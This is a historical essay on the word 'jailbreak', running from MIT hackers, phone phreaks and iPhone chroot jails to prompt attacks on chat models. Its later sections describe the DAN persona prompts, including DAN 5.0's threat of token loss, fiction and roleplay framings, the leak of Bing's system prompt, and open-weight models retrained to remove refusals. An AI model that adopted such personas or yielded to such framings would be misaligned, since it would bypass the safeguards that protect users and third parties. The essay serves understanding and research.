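# Jailbreaking language models and its roots in earlier hacking: words, communities and practices

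## Background: exploits, hackers and language models

Jailbreaking a language model means prompting it to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. A language model is a program that has learned to write text by training on a very large body of it. ChatGPT and Claude are chat products built on such models, and their developers try to make them withhold some things, such as help with making weapons. People began getting round those limits as soon as ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes how users posted screenshots of their successes on Twitter and Reddit at the time.

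Most of the vocabulary of jailbreaking is older than language models. "Jailbreak" came from phone owners who removed the maker's restrictions from their own devices, and "prompt injection", a related attack, was named after an attack on databases. "Exploit", "patch" and "disclosure" came from people who had spent decades breaking into computers or defending them. These words were used for programs with definite flaws that their makers could find and fix, a description that only partly fits language models.

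### Security terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that lets someone do what its security rules forbid. One of the oldest kinds is the buffer overflow, which CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, explains in *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025). A buffer overflow occurs when a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data, doesn't check the data's length, and writes past the end of that memory. This may overwrite the address that tells the processor where to continue. An attacker who chooses the data carefully can then make the processor run it as if it were part of the program.

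An exploit is a working method, often a program, for taking advantage of a vulnerability. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris released a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, and it brought down much of the early internet. The worm was an exploit that used a vulnerability in the Unix mail program sendmail. A vulnerability can exist in a system for years before anyone writes an exploit for it, and software makers have sometimes taken that as a reason to do nothing about it.

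Privilege is what a user or program is allowed to do on a system. Microsoft let people embed small programs called macros in office documents. These macros ran with the full privileges of whoever opened the file, so a document from a stranger could delete anything its reader could delete. On a Unix-like system, the account with the highest privilege is named root. Someone with root access can read any file, install any program and switch off the system's protections. Phone jailbreakers wanted root access to phones they owned.

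A patch is a change by the maker that closes a vulnerability or blocks a known attack. Microsoft releases most of its patches on a fixed monthly date, "Patch Tuesday", but its Edge browser will ask the user to restart sooner for an urgent one. A patch helps only where someone installs it. When a flaw called log4shell became known in late 2021 in log4j, a widely used logging component, administrators first had to search frantically for the systems that contained log4j. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about before a patch exists, so the maker has had zero days to respond. An example is a hole in a web browser that thieves use before its developers have heard of it.

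### Hackers, phreaks and crackers

In the late 1950s, members of the Tech Model Railroad Club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used "hack" for a project that showed style and technical skill and was done largely for pleasure. The word "hacker" at first had nothing to do with crime. Steven Levy's chapter *The Tech Model Railroad Club* describes how one member, Peter Samson, entered a basement room of unguarded accounting machines, which he and some friends started using "without any authorization whatsoever".

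Levy, a journalist, distilled the outlook of these students into a "hacker ethic" in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984). It has six tenets:

- Access to computers, and to anything that might teach you how the world works, should be unlimited and total.
- All information should be free.
- Mistrust authority and promote decentralisation.
- Judge hackers by the quality of their work, whatever their age, race, rank or qualifications.
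- A program can be beautiful, and writing one can be an art.
- Computers can improve people's lives.

None of the students wrote this down. By Levy's account they agreed on it silently, but it showed in what they did. They kept useful programs in a drawer by the console, where anyone could take one and improve it. They also competed. For months they tried to shorten a routine that printed numbers in decimal form, and got stuck at about fifty instructions. Then a quiet hacker named Jenson pinned up a version with forty-six, and one of the others recalled that they knew the contest was over. Credit went to whoever found a solution first and could show the code. When the club needed parts, a few members waited until dark and took them from the storerooms, which none of them seemed to regard as stealing.

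Levy admired these people, and Thomas Haigh's critical history, *When Hackers Were Heroes*, adds some of what he left out. Programmers in the 1950s normally squeezed programs into very few instructions because the machines required it. MIT was unusual in having computers to spare, so students could play with them without giving a reason. The Department of Defense paid for the laboratory where the later hackers denounced hierarchy, and the culture was exclusively male. The ethic remained an ideal despite all this. Coleman (2012), in *Phreaks, Hackers, and Trolls*, notes that academics, journalists and hackers themselves commonly use it to define a hacker.

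Phone phreaks, who explored the telephone network and made free calls on it, had no such patron. They exploited AT&T's decision to carry its long-distance network's control signals on the same line as callers' voices. A caller who produced one of those signals, a tone of 2,600 hertz, could take over a long-distance line and then use further tones to route a call anywhere. A toy whistle from boxes of Cap'n Crunch cereal produced the right pitch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) credits the discovery to John Draper, who called himself Captain Crunch, but an informant in Ron Rosenbaum's 1971 Esquire article, *Secrets of the Little Blue Box*, credited an unnamed phreak and said Draper only took his nickname from the whistle.

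That informant, whom Rosenbaum calls Al Gilbertson, built "blue boxes", which generated the tones electronically. Gilbertson had found the frequencies in a technical journal. Bell later pulled the issue from libraries, but phreaks were already sharing lists of the organ keys that would reproduce each tone and mailing cassettes of the tones to people without an organ. Draper told Rosenbaum that free calls were not his aim: "I'm learning about a system." Others sold tools, so a trade existed alongside free sharing from early on. Gilbertson had sold blue boxes at $1,500 each and described an order for a thousand more, at $300 each, from a Las Vegas gambling syndicate.

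The phreaks also made handles, or pseudonyms, standard. Rosenbaum's contacts included Dr. No and The Cheshire Cat. According to *John Draper, aka 'Captain Crunch'*, phreaks used handles to hide from the telephone companies and the government. They had reason to worry, since the FBI arrested Draper in May 1972. At a phreak convention in New York the following year, which Rosenbaum (1973) covered in *Hackers Before There Were 'Hackers'*, people wore false noses and Lone Ranger masks while they traded secrets. But a handle could also carry a reputation. Draper feared exposure, yet he boasted to a reporter that his unit was the most famous in the country.

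In the 1980s hackers moved to bulletin board systems, which were computers, often in somebody's home, that people dialled into by modem to leave messages and files. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Hacking Security*, describe hackers there swapping tips on how to get into different kinds of machine, while some formed secret groups that competed to control more of them. System administrators read the same boards to learn how to defend themselves. Pirated software also circulated there, including games from which crackers had removed the copy protection that publishers put on the disks. Inie and colleagues write that for many crackers this was a cat-and-mouse hobby, pursued with little thought of money. A cracked game often opened with a screen naming the group that had cracked it.

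Phrack, an electronic magazine that started in 1985, gave the scene something like a literature. Issue 7, which Phrack's archive dates to September 1986, lists every author by handle in its contents and includes a profile of a hacker known as Scan Man. It also carried *The Conscience of a Hacker*, which Loyd Blankenship had written as The Mentor that January, shortly after being arrested. The essay's most quoted line is "We explore… and you call us criminals," which Bruce Schneier reprinted on its fortieth anniversary in *1980s Hacker Manifesto* (2026). Levy found the same claim to free access at MIT, but without the grievance, since MIT had mostly let its hackers in.

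During the 1990s, some hackers in the underground began publishing vulnerabilities openly because software makers dismissed private reports as "theoretical". By the early 2000s, many of those makers were hiring hackers. A faction that called itself "anti-security" objected and wanted exploits to stay within the underground, so even people who broke into things for fun never all agreed that "information should be free".

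### A chat model as a target

A chat model receives a stream of text and continues it. It computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the stream and repeats. Anything meant to shape the answer has to be in that stream. The stream usually starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions written by the company running the application and is normally hidden from the user. A shop might use it to keep an assistant on the subject of the shop's products. After the system prompt come the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and any web page or e-mail that the application has fetched. CERT.at summarises the relation between instructions and data as "Both is text." Special markers show where each part begins, but commands have no separate channel.

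AT&T had the same problem because its phone network carried control tones on the same channel as callers' voices. Gilbertson guessed in 1971 that fixing this would cost the company a few billion dollars and take twenty years. In the 1980s, a new standard called Signaling System 7 moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling no longer worked. Schneier doubts that language models can be fixed the same way, because the text a model reads is supposed to change what it does.

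AI companies rank instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" among the company, the developers who build on its models, and the users. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, so OpenAI's limits override a user's request for help making a bomb. The October 2026 revision kept an updated version of this chain, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The chain resembles Unix privileges, but Unix checks an account's rights each time a program tries to open a file, and the wording of a request can't change the result. The model, by contrast, follows the chain of command because training has made it likely to do so.

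Refusal training works in the same way. The developer gives the model many examples of forbidden requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining. Anthropic states in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that it trains its model, Claude, to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. This training produces a strong tendency to refuse, spread over billions of numbers inside the model, so an engineer cannot open a file and point to the rule.

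Because that tendency can fail, some developers add safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check a model's inputs or outputs and block what they judge dangerous. Anthropic trained its first set on artificial examples generated from written rules that allow college chemistry homework but prohibit making certain banned chemicals. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in tests these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and made the model refuse slightly more harmless questions. The newer version works in two stages. A probe that requires little computation checks all traffic, using the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger classifier, which examines the question and answer together. This version increases computation by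 about 1%, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

Attacking a language model differs from attacking ordinary software because the input is plain language. Getting round the controls on a phone takes specialised knowledge, as Inie and colleagues point out, whereas anyone who can write a sentence can try to talk a chatbot out of its rules. Plain language also makes attacks harder to filter. A filter can recognise a fragment of Python or of SQL, the language of database queries, but almost any English sentence could be an instruction to a model.

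A chat model's behaviour is also learned, and it can vary even when the prompt doesn't. Ordinary programs mostly do the same thing with the same input, and when one misbehaves, an engineer can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code. A chat model's output is typically somewhat random, so a prompt that fails once may work on the next attempt. Attacks on models therefore have success rates, such as the 86% figure from Anthropic. The whistle didn't need a success rate because, by Gilbertson's account, any tone within thirty cycles per second of the right one would work.

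Finally, the best-known chat models run on the provider's machines. A cracker had the game disk and could work on it unobserved for as long as necessary. Someone attacking ChatGPT or Claude sends every attempt to the company, which can inspect the traffic, close the account, or change the safeguards overnight without asking anyone to install a patch. This is closer to phone phreaking. Phreaks also worked on a live network that belonged to someone else, and Gilbertson attributed a recent run of arrests to billing computers flagging two-hour calls to directory enquiries. Open-weight models are the exception, since their developers publish the trained model as a file to download. Anyone who runs one on their own machine can leave out the classifiers and, with some further training, remove most of the refusals too.

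## Device jailbreaking: how it worked and who did it

Phone jailbreakers, like the crackers of the 1980s, worked on a product they had bought and could take home. The practice got its name from people who removed the restrictions on Apple's iPhone, which went on sale in the United States on 29 June 2007. Buyers could not install third-party programs on it, and it worked only on AT&T's network. It also lacked copy and paste, video recording and custom ringtones. Hackers gained access to its files within two weeks of its release.

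### From Unix jails to the iPhone

Unix arranges a machine's files in a tree, with a single "root directory" (unrelated to the root account) at the top. The Unix command chroot, which dates from 1979, makes a program treat another directory as the root. In an example from an O'Reilly guide to iPhone hacks, chroot makes a user's home folder the top of the tree, so he cannot name any file outside it. Administrators came to call this a chroot jail.

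In *An Evening with Berferd*, Cheswick describes an early jail that he and his colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories built in 1991, where they held and watched a hacker who kept attacking their internet gateway. Local experts had told Cheswick that a chroot jail was not perfectly secure, but that escape would be very difficult if certain programs were missing from it.

People soon began writing about escape from these jails. Dennis (1998), in *Breakin' Out of the chroot() Jail*, answered a Linux Gazette reader about a weakness he had already pointed out, that anyone who became root inside a jail might break out of it. In 2000 the FreeBSD project, which makes a free version of Unix, made the nickname "jail" the official name of a feature. Kamp and Watson (2000), in *Jails*, presented it as a way of confining even the root account. It was stricter than chroot, which according to McKusick still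 let a confined program observe and interfere with programs outside. That December Etelavuori (2000), in *Exploiting Kernel Buffer Overflows FreeBSD Style*, promised readers of the Bugtraq security mailing list a method for "Breaking Out of Jail".

The iPhone had a literal jail, a single folder to which Apple confined the service that received music and photos from iTunes, Apple's desktop program. Apple did this with chroot, a feature of Unix, from which the iPhone's software descends. Sanglard, who reconstructed the summer of 2007 from archived web pages, found that a group named the iPhone Dev Team got out of that folder around 8 July. The team credited a member called Nightwatch with the "jail exploit".

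The press was slower to adopt the word. *iPhone hackers add ring tones, wallpaper* (Manjoo, 2007) reported the break-in on 10 July, quoting the hackers' phrase "we have owned the filesystem", and did not mention jails. In October, *Preliminary iPhone 1.1.1 'Jailbreak', Ringtones Soon?* (MacRumors, 2007) put "jailbreak" in quotation marks and explained it.

People close to the work later confirmed the derivation. The Apple Wiki's *iPhone Hacking Presentation* preserves notes from a 2009 talk by George Hotz, who had worked with the Dev Team as a teenager. According to the notes, "jail" means a chroot jail. *Breaking Into and Setting Up the iPhone*, a Safari Books Online manual for iPhone programmers, defines jailbreaking as breaking free from one. In a 2011 history of the scene, The Next Web traced the term to the phrase "escape from jail" in the hackers' chat channel. This fits the other accounts,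 since people trying to get out of a chroot jail would naturally talk about escape.

The term's origin in chroot is well documented, though the first use of "jailbreak" is harder to identify. FreeBSD's role is more doubtful, because Apple had used plain chroot and the notes on Hotz's talk link to the FreeBSD paper only as further reading. The meaning had also begun to broaden. O'Reilly's guide applies "jail" to anything that restricts access to certain directories and limits which programs can run, and "jailbreak" came to mean removing all such limits, whether or not chroot was involved.

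### What a jailbreak changes

Apple's control over the iPhone came to depend on code signing and sandboxing. To sign a program, Apple or a developer it has approved uses a secret key to compute a number from the program's contents. The phone checks that number with a matching public key and refuses to run unapproved programs or programs altered after signing. Sandboxing confines each approved app to its own files and the services Apple lets it use.

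The checks begin when the phone starts up. Each stage of the start-up software verifies the signature of the next before running it. The last stage is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program may do. Sanglard thinks the first iPhone did not check the signatures of individual programs and that Apple probably added that check in its 1.1.1 update of September 2007.

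The first jailbreak therefore didn't need to modify the kernel. iTunes had a restore mode for repairing broken phones, and in that mode it could write to any part of the phone's storage. The Dev Team worked out which commands iTunes was sending and used them to replace two configuration files. One change made the system files writable, and the other started a second copy of the file-transfer service outside the jail. After a restart, iTunes could access all the files on the phone.

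Later jailbreaks usually needed a chain of flaws. The first, perhaps in the web browser, let the jailbreaker run code on the phone, but only inside the sandbox. Another flaw, in the kernel, let that code write to the kernel's memory and change the instructions that enforced Apple's rules. The kernel then stopped rejecting unsigned programs, stopped confining apps, and let the owner alter system files. *Fried Apples Jailbreak DIY* (Bazaliy, 2017), prepared for a security conference, divides the job into four steps: write the exploit chain, patch out the restrictions, install a program that stays on the phone, and add Cydia, a store for unapproved software. People who had found no flaws of their own could build the exploit chain from other people's published write-ups, then follow the same remaining steps.

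Whether a jailbreak survived a restart depended on where its changes were stored. Changes made only in the kernel's memory disappeared when the phone lost power, and it loaded Apple's original kernel the next time it started. An "untethered" jailbreak left something in permanent storage that repeated the attack at every start. evasi0n, which a team called the evad3rs released in 2013, did this by editing a list of commands that the phone ran while starting up. A "tethered" jailbreak left nothing that could repeat the attack, so the phone could not start properly without help. Sophos, a security company, warned that if the battery of such a phone ran down, its owner would have to plug it into a laptop to restart it. With some other tools, the phone started normally but without the jailbreak until the owner ran the tool again.

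Apple's restrictions had also protected iPhone owners. Sophos knew of only two worms, Ikee and Duh, that had spread by themselves from iPhone to iPhone. Both infected only jailbroken phones, because the jailbreak had inadvertently opened them to remote connections.

### Unlocking and rooting

News reports often confused jailbreaking with unlocking, which means making a phone work with any carrier's SIM card. TechRadar's *Hackers jailbreak iPhone SDK*, for instance, uses both words for the same break-in. Hackers distinguished between the terms, as in The iPhone Wiki's *Up to Speed*: a jailbreak gives full power to write files and run programs, an unlock lets the user choose a carrier, and "activation" bypasses the compulsory sign-up through iTunes.

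Jailbreaking differs from unlocking because an iPhone contains two computers. Jailbreaks attacked the one that runs the apps, while unlocks attacked the baseband, which runs the radio with its own processor, memory and software. The baseband would release its lock to AT&T only for a code that the Dev Team believed to be unique to each phone, and after a few wrong guesses it locked permanently. The team's program anySIM rewrote the baseband's software so that it accepted any code.

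Hotz called unlocking "very distinct from jailbreaking" in a post reprinted in iClarified's *Geohot Tells Dev-Team to Release iPhone Jailbreak* (2008), but owners often had to jailbreak their phones first to run the unlocking program. The Next Web wrote that a great many people jailbroke their phones only to unlock them.

The equivalent of jailbreaking on Android phones is usually called rooting, after the root account that the owner gains access to. Most Android phones let people install apps from outside Google's store, so people root them mainly to change the system itself. Some makers let owners unlock the start-up software, in which case rooting may not require an exploit.

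### The groups and their motives

The Dev Team worked publicly at first. Its website had a status bar with six milestones, from decrypting the phone's software to unlocking it, and the team posted eight updates on 3 July 2007. Sanglard followed them from Canada, where Apple did not sell the iPhone until a year later. For people in his position, the unlock was the goal.

Hotz was the first to unlock an iPhone, which he announced on 24 August 2007. Cult of Mac describes him using a soldering tool. He traded the phone to the founder of Certicell for a Nissan 350Z and three new iPhones. On 12 September, the Dev Team published complete instructions for its own software-only unlock. *Dubious achievement* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008) reported that by February 2008, estimates of the number of unlocked iPhones ranged from 800,000 to 1.5 million.

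Other owners wanted software that Apple didn't offer. The first uses included ringtones, wallpaper, and a game in which the player blasted Zunes, Microsoft's rival music players. An unofficial app store called Installer appeared that summer. In early 2008 Jay Freeman, a programmer known as saurik, released Cydia, which he named after the genus of the codling moth, whose larvae are the worms found in apples. Cydia was a catalogue from which owners of jailbroken phones could install apps and "tweaks" (small changes to the system), most of which were free.

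After Apple opened its own App Store in July 2008, iPhone owners in the United States still had no picture messaging and could not share the phone's data connection with a laptop. Jailbreak apps provided both, so Elmer-DeWitt was premature in judging that the needs the Dev Team had served were largely gone. In August 2009, Freeman estimated that Cydia was on about 10% of all iPhones, or roughly four million.

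Opponents of jailbreaking stressed that it enabled piracy, because a phone that no longer checks signatures will run cracked copies of paid apps as well as home-made apps. According to Sophos, jailbreakers replied that people could also reach pirated material through an ordinary iPhone's browser, and that nobody wanted to ban browsers. They also argued that they owned the hardware. Since 2010, a US exemption from copyright law has let them jailbreak phones to run lawfully obtained apps.

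The people who found the flaws were motivated partly by the contest itself. Vice's history of the scene ranks the Dev Team, Chronic Dev and the evad3rs among the best iPhone hackers of their generation, and says they made "both sport and crusade" of breaking into the phone. The Dev Team's progress reports read like a scoreboard, with entries such as "we now own activation". When Apple released its 1.1.1 update two weeks after the unlock, the team reset its status bar and began again.

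### JailbreakMe

At first, jailbreaking a phone took patience. A 2007 guide to the first public method, which Cult of Mac later found, had dozens of steps, many of which were commands that had to be typed exactly. JailbreakMe, which appeared that autumn, let people jailbreak a phone by visiting a website in its browser instead.

The site sent the browser a specially made TIFF image. The iPhone displayed such images using an old version of a common piece of software, which had a buffer overflow. This caused part of the image to run as a program, which carried out the jailbreak. The Apple Wiki's notes trace the trick to people who hacked Sony's PlayStation Portable, a handheld games console.

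The method didn't require the owner's consent, so a criminal could have put a similar image on any web page and taken over the phone of anyone who opened it. Apple's 1.1.2 update closed the hole, which protected owners from such pages but also removed the easiest jailbreak. Hackers at first got round this by telling people to downgrade to 1.1.1, jailbreak the phone, and then update.

A hacker known as comex led work on new versions of JailbreakMe in 2010 and 2011, which used flaws in how the phone handled PDF documents. According to The Next Web, two million people used the 2011 version in its first two days. A working attack on current iPhones was now on a public website, where anyone could study and adapt it before Apple had a patch ready. Comex therefore offered a fix through Cydia. Only jailbroken phones could install it, so for a short time phones without Apple's protections were safer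 from this attack than phones that still had them. Jailbreakers had long argued, as Sophos notes, that a jailbreak may be the only way to repair a bug that Apple hasn't fixed.

### Holding back, rivalry and recruitment

Once a group released a jailbreak, Apple could take it apart and find the security hole it used. iClarified's *iPhone Dev-Team Says Geohot Using Stolen Code* (2008) reprints a July 2008 statement in which the Dev Team explained how it dealt with this. Users were clamouring for a jailbreak of the new iPhone 3G, and the team had one but was still testing it. The team argued that if it released a crude version early, other people would sell it or turn it into something that wrecked phones. Apple would also learn of the hole, which might exist in several generations of iPhone, and revealing it in the middle of a product's development could waste it. The team compared this to showing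 one's hand too early in poker. If it waited until a new model or system had shipped, Apple would already have sold phones with the hole in them.

This required secrecy. Most members of the Dev Team had never met and they seldom knew each other's real names, but they followed what they called a "hacker code". Its main rule was to keep certain information inside the team, and any release needed a majority vote. The MIT students had shared their programs freely, and the Dev Team had also begun in the open. It became guarded because, unlike the students, it had an opponent who would read whatever it published.

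The statement also attacked Hotz. The team claimed it had asked him to leave in 2007 because he would not keep its secrets, and that somebody had now leaked its exploit to him, which he was using to force an early release. Hotz had warned on his blog that he might publish a jailbreak himself if the team delayed, and in the same post he accused another hacker, Zibri, of stealing exploits. The notes on his 2009 talk give a different account of the split, in which the group turned secretive and he decided to publish a "manifesto". In both accounts, they fell out over who could decide to release what the group knew.

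The Dev Team released PwnageTool 2.0 on 19 July 2008, eight days after the iPhone 3G went on sale. The Next Web (2011) credits PwnageTool as the first tool to let owners jailbreak through a simple graphical interface. That December, many of the team's members met for the first time at a hacker congress in Berlin. According to iClarified's *iPhone Dev-Team Reveals How the iPhone Was Hacked* (2008), they said there that at least 180 people on Apple's corporate network regularly used the tool.

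Apple also recruited from the jailbreaking community. It hired the creator of MobileNotifier, a jailbreak app, shortly before announcing a similar new notification system in June 2011. Later that summer, comex began an internship there. Sony instead sued Hotz in 2011 for jailbreaking its PlayStation 3.

By the iPhone's tenth anniversary in 2017, Apple had made the phone much harder to break into, and paid security research had largely replaced hobbyist jailbreaking. Gruber (2017) quoted the line "that Wild West is gone" from the technology site Motherboard. Jailbreaks still appeared, but some groups now used flaws that were no longer secret. In early 2021 the unc0ver team released a jailbreak for every version of iOS from 11.0 to 14.3, using a kernel flaw that attackers had already exploited. Apple had fixed the flaw a month earlier, so the jailbreak worked only on phones without the update.

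## How the word "jailbreak" passed to chatbots

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, people had been jailbreaking phones for fifteen years. By the next day, Twitter users were applying the word to the chatbot, apparently without feeling any need to explain it. Most of those who later spelled out the comparison with phones were journalists and academics.

### The first uses

People made language models misbehave before ChatGPT, but they had other names for it. In September 2022, users who got GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to ignore its instructions called this "prompt injection". That autumn, researchers wrote about "goal hijacking" and "prompt leaking". Anthropic's testers got a model to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character, and called this a "roleplay attack". *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Naik and colleagues, 2023) reports that "jailbreak"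 came into use soon after "prompt injection" as another word for the same thing. The earliest example it cites dates from after ChatGPT's release. Somebody may have applied the word to GPT-3 before then, but if so it didn't catch on.

On 1 December, a Twitter user advertised a way to "bypass" ChatGPT's alignment. A few hours later another user, Alice Maz, wrote of seeing "a few people jailbreaking safeguards openai put on chatgpt" and wanting to try it. *Jailbreaking*, a page from Learn Prompting's online course, lists both posts, and their dates come from their Twitter ID numbers, which encode the time of posting. Late that evening in America, a third user posted "ChatGPT jailbreaking itself", so by the end of the day the verb had been applied to the chatbot as well as to its safeguards.

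Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected the first methods in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, where he used "jailbreak" without defining it. Users had asked for forbidden material as fiction, verse, lines for an actor, or examples of what an AI should not write. One had got ChatGPT to suggest more ways around its own safeguards. Some attempts failed, including one by a user who claimed to need the information for a novel. Mowshowitz also saw signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards.

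On 4 December, Willison (2022) described in *A new AI game* trying to get ChatGPT to list ideas for crimes, and noted that people were calling this "jailbreaking". Willison, a programmer who had been writing about prompt injection since September, thought jailbreaking was "subtly different" from it. When Inie and colleagues began interviewing people about the activity that December, they found no settled name for it, and they eventually chose "red teaming".

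The noun also changed meaning. It had referred to an operation on a phone, or the software that performed it, but with ChatGPT it usually meant a piece of text that anyone could copy and paste.

### DAN and Jailbreak Chat

The most famous of these texts was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which told ChatGPT to play an AI with no rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traces it to a December 2022 Reddit post by walkerspider, a 22-year-old student who gave his name only as Walker. He had seen other users make ChatGPT talk like a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) reports that he spent about an hour and a half testing his prompt.

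Walker may not deserve all the credit for DAN. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates the first DAN guide to 15 December and attributes it to a different Reddit account, Seabout. Rao and colleagues cite two further accounts for DAN's popularity on Reddit.

When the DAN prompt stopped working, other users reworded it and numbered the new versions DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on, like software releases. DAN 5.0, by a user called SessionGloomy, went viral in February 2023. It set up a game in which ChatGPT lost tokens whenever it broke character and would "cease to exist" when it ran out, though users couldn't carry out this threat. One DAN author told Inverse that he had written his version partly to "join the leagues" of DAN creators, at a time when "jailbreaking wasn't a big thing".

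The word reached the general press through the DAN prompt. In February 2023, Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* put the word in quotation marks, as MacRumors had done for the iPhone in 2007. The Washington Post did the same that month and described a jailbreak as "a creative way to bypass the safeguards".

The word soon appeared in the name of a website, Jailbreak Chat, where Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, collected prompts. In April 2023, Fortune (2023) described one that cast ChatGPT as the user's "evil confidant" and got it to explain how to pick a lock. Wired interviewed Albert that year and called jailbreaking a language model "similar" to jailbreaking an iPhone.

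### How papers explained the word

Academics took the word from these users. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early paper on why safety training fails, refers to the spread of "jailbreaks" on social media since ChatGPT's release. Another early study, which Inie and colleagues describe, sorted 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, so the word came from the same source as the data.

Researchers then had to define the term, and many added a sentence on its origin. *Self-Deception* (August 2023) describes a jailbreak as exploiting flaws in a target "such as an iOS device" to get round its developers' restrictions. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024) has a similar sentence about smartphones, and *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) has one about Apple's iOS. Others give a more general origin. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) derives the word from "software security", where it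 means bypassing a manufacturer's restrictions to gain higher privileges. Rao and colleagues trace it to privilege escalation, in which a user or program gains rights that the operating system had withheld.

These sentences are roughly right, but none mentions the chroot jail that gave the practice its name, and some also omit the phone's owner. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* defines jailbreaking a phone as gaining "unauthorized access and control over the device", which sounds like breaking into somebody else's phone. People who jailbroke iPhones nearly always did it to their own phones. By describing the phone jailbreak as an attack on a target, the papers made it look more like jailbreaking a chatbot than it was.

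### Testing the comparison

The best case for the comparison comes from a commenter on *Stop calling it jailbreaking ChatGPT*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The commenter quoted a definition of jailbreaking as overcoming limits deliberately placed in a computer system "for security, administrative, or marketing reasons", and called it a perfect fit. The definition does describe both cases, since Apple and OpenAI each set limits on what every customer could do with a product, and some customers wanted the product without them.

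iPhone jailbreakers owned their phones, but ChatGPT's users only have accounts on a service that OpenAI runs, so they can't argue that they are modifying their own property, and they can't refuse an update. An iPhone owner could keep a jailbreak working by staying on an old version of iOS, but OpenAI's technology chief told The Washington Post in December 2022 that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week.

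Phone jailbreaks altered configuration files or the kernel, but a jailbreak prompt only adds text for the model to read and leaves the program and the model's weights unchanged. It also gives the user much less control than root access gave a phone's owner. A successful prompt gets the user some answers, but no access to OpenAI's servers or other people's conversations. The term "privilege escalation" therefore fits phone jailbreaks better than jailbreak prompts.

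The effect of a prompt doesn't last, either. *Self-Deception* describes the model as "temporarily" ignoring its restrictions. The prompt doesn't carry over to a new conversation, and even within one conversation ChatGPT could slip out of the DAN role. The nearest equivalent on a phone is a jailbreak that disappeared at every restart, but the owner could expect that jailbreak to work again as long as the phone's software stayed the same. A prompt may fail on its second use, and some users found that Walker's had stopped working within days.

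Jailbreaking a phone and jailbreaking a chatbot differ most in who can be harmed. Jailbreaking a phone mainly put its owner at risk, as when the Ikee and Duh worms spread among jailbroken iPhones. It could also harm others, because piracy cost app developers money and a published flaw could help criminals. A chatbot's forbidden output may itself be meant for use against someone else. The Washington Post mentions instructions for phishing scams, and *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2024) describes a user extracting other people's e-mail addresses and phone numbers from a model. Many jailbreaks do far less damage, as when DAN blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's murder and predicted the minute at which AI would escape human control.

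### Hard cases

404 Media reports that people frustrated with the filters on ChatGPT and on companion apps such as Replika make and share "jailbroken" chatbots based on open-source models. The word may cover both retrained models and ready-made prompts here. Retraining a downloaded model until it stops refusing is the closest equivalent to jailbreaking a phone, because people modify the file on their own copy and the change lasts. Definitions of jailbreaking that mention only prompts exclude this practice.

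Even so, the retrained model is easier to spread than a phone jailbreak. Phone jailbreakers also shared their tools, but each tool worked only on phones with a particular flaw, which Apple could fix in its next update. Anyone who receives a retrained model's file can use it without knowing any tricks, and the original developer can't patch the copies.

Revealing a system prompt is harder to classify. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a 21-year-old start-up founder, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to disclose its hidden instructions, which included its code name, Sydney, and an order to keep its rules secret because they were "confidential and permanent". The Washington Post called this prompt injection. Rao and colleagues count prompt leaking as a jailbreak, because they define a jailbreak as malicious text meant to make a model depart from its developers' intent. Their definition is broad enough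 to include getting a Hindi sentence out of an app that its developers told to translate English into Spanish.

The Bing leak does fit a narrower definition, since Microsoft had told the chatbot to withhold those rules. But Liu did not switch the rules off by reading them, just as reading a phone's configuration file does not change it.

### What the metaphor suggests

The metaphor is most misleading when it casts the chatbot as a prisoner. In 2007 the iPhone's jail confined a file-transfer service, and nobody thought of the phone as a captive, but once people began jailbreaking chatbots, they soon came to see them that way. The DAN prompt described its character as having "broken free of the typical confines of AI", and Walker summed up his aim as "Be your real self". On Twitter, Dexter Storey wrote that Microsoft had tried to lock Sydney in a "super max prison" and that the internet had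 broken it out in less than a week. Ozdic, a dictionary website, defines a jailbreak as a prompt that "frees" a language model from its ethical restrictions.

*Stop calling it jailbreaking ChatGPT* argues against this idea. A language model has learned patterns from all sorts of text, both kind and hateful, and a prompt selects which of them shape the answer. OpenAI's training made the model much more likely to write like a careful, law-abiding assistant than in any other style. A jailbreak moves the model far enough from that style to produce another, which in the post's words is "in no way more 'true'" than the first. The new role also has limits, since an "Italian mobster" is a poor source of advice on breastfeeding.

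DAN's behaviour supports this account. It confidently answered questions that nobody could answer, which fits a character who can "do anything" but is poor evidence of suppressed knowledge. The threat in DAN 5.0 worked for a similar reason. As The Washington Post explained, ChatGPT had learned to produce a plausible reply to whatever it received, and a plausible reply to a death threat is to act afraid and comply.

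The post goes too far when it concludes that nothing was ever locked. OpenAI's training did restrict what users could get, and some users wanted to remove that restriction, whatever they believed about a hidden self. One reply pointed out that a jailbroken iPhone also has drawbacks, such as trouble with warranty repairs, and people still call it jailbroken. The argument also covers only the model, not safety classifiers, which can block a dangerous answer whichever character the model is playing.

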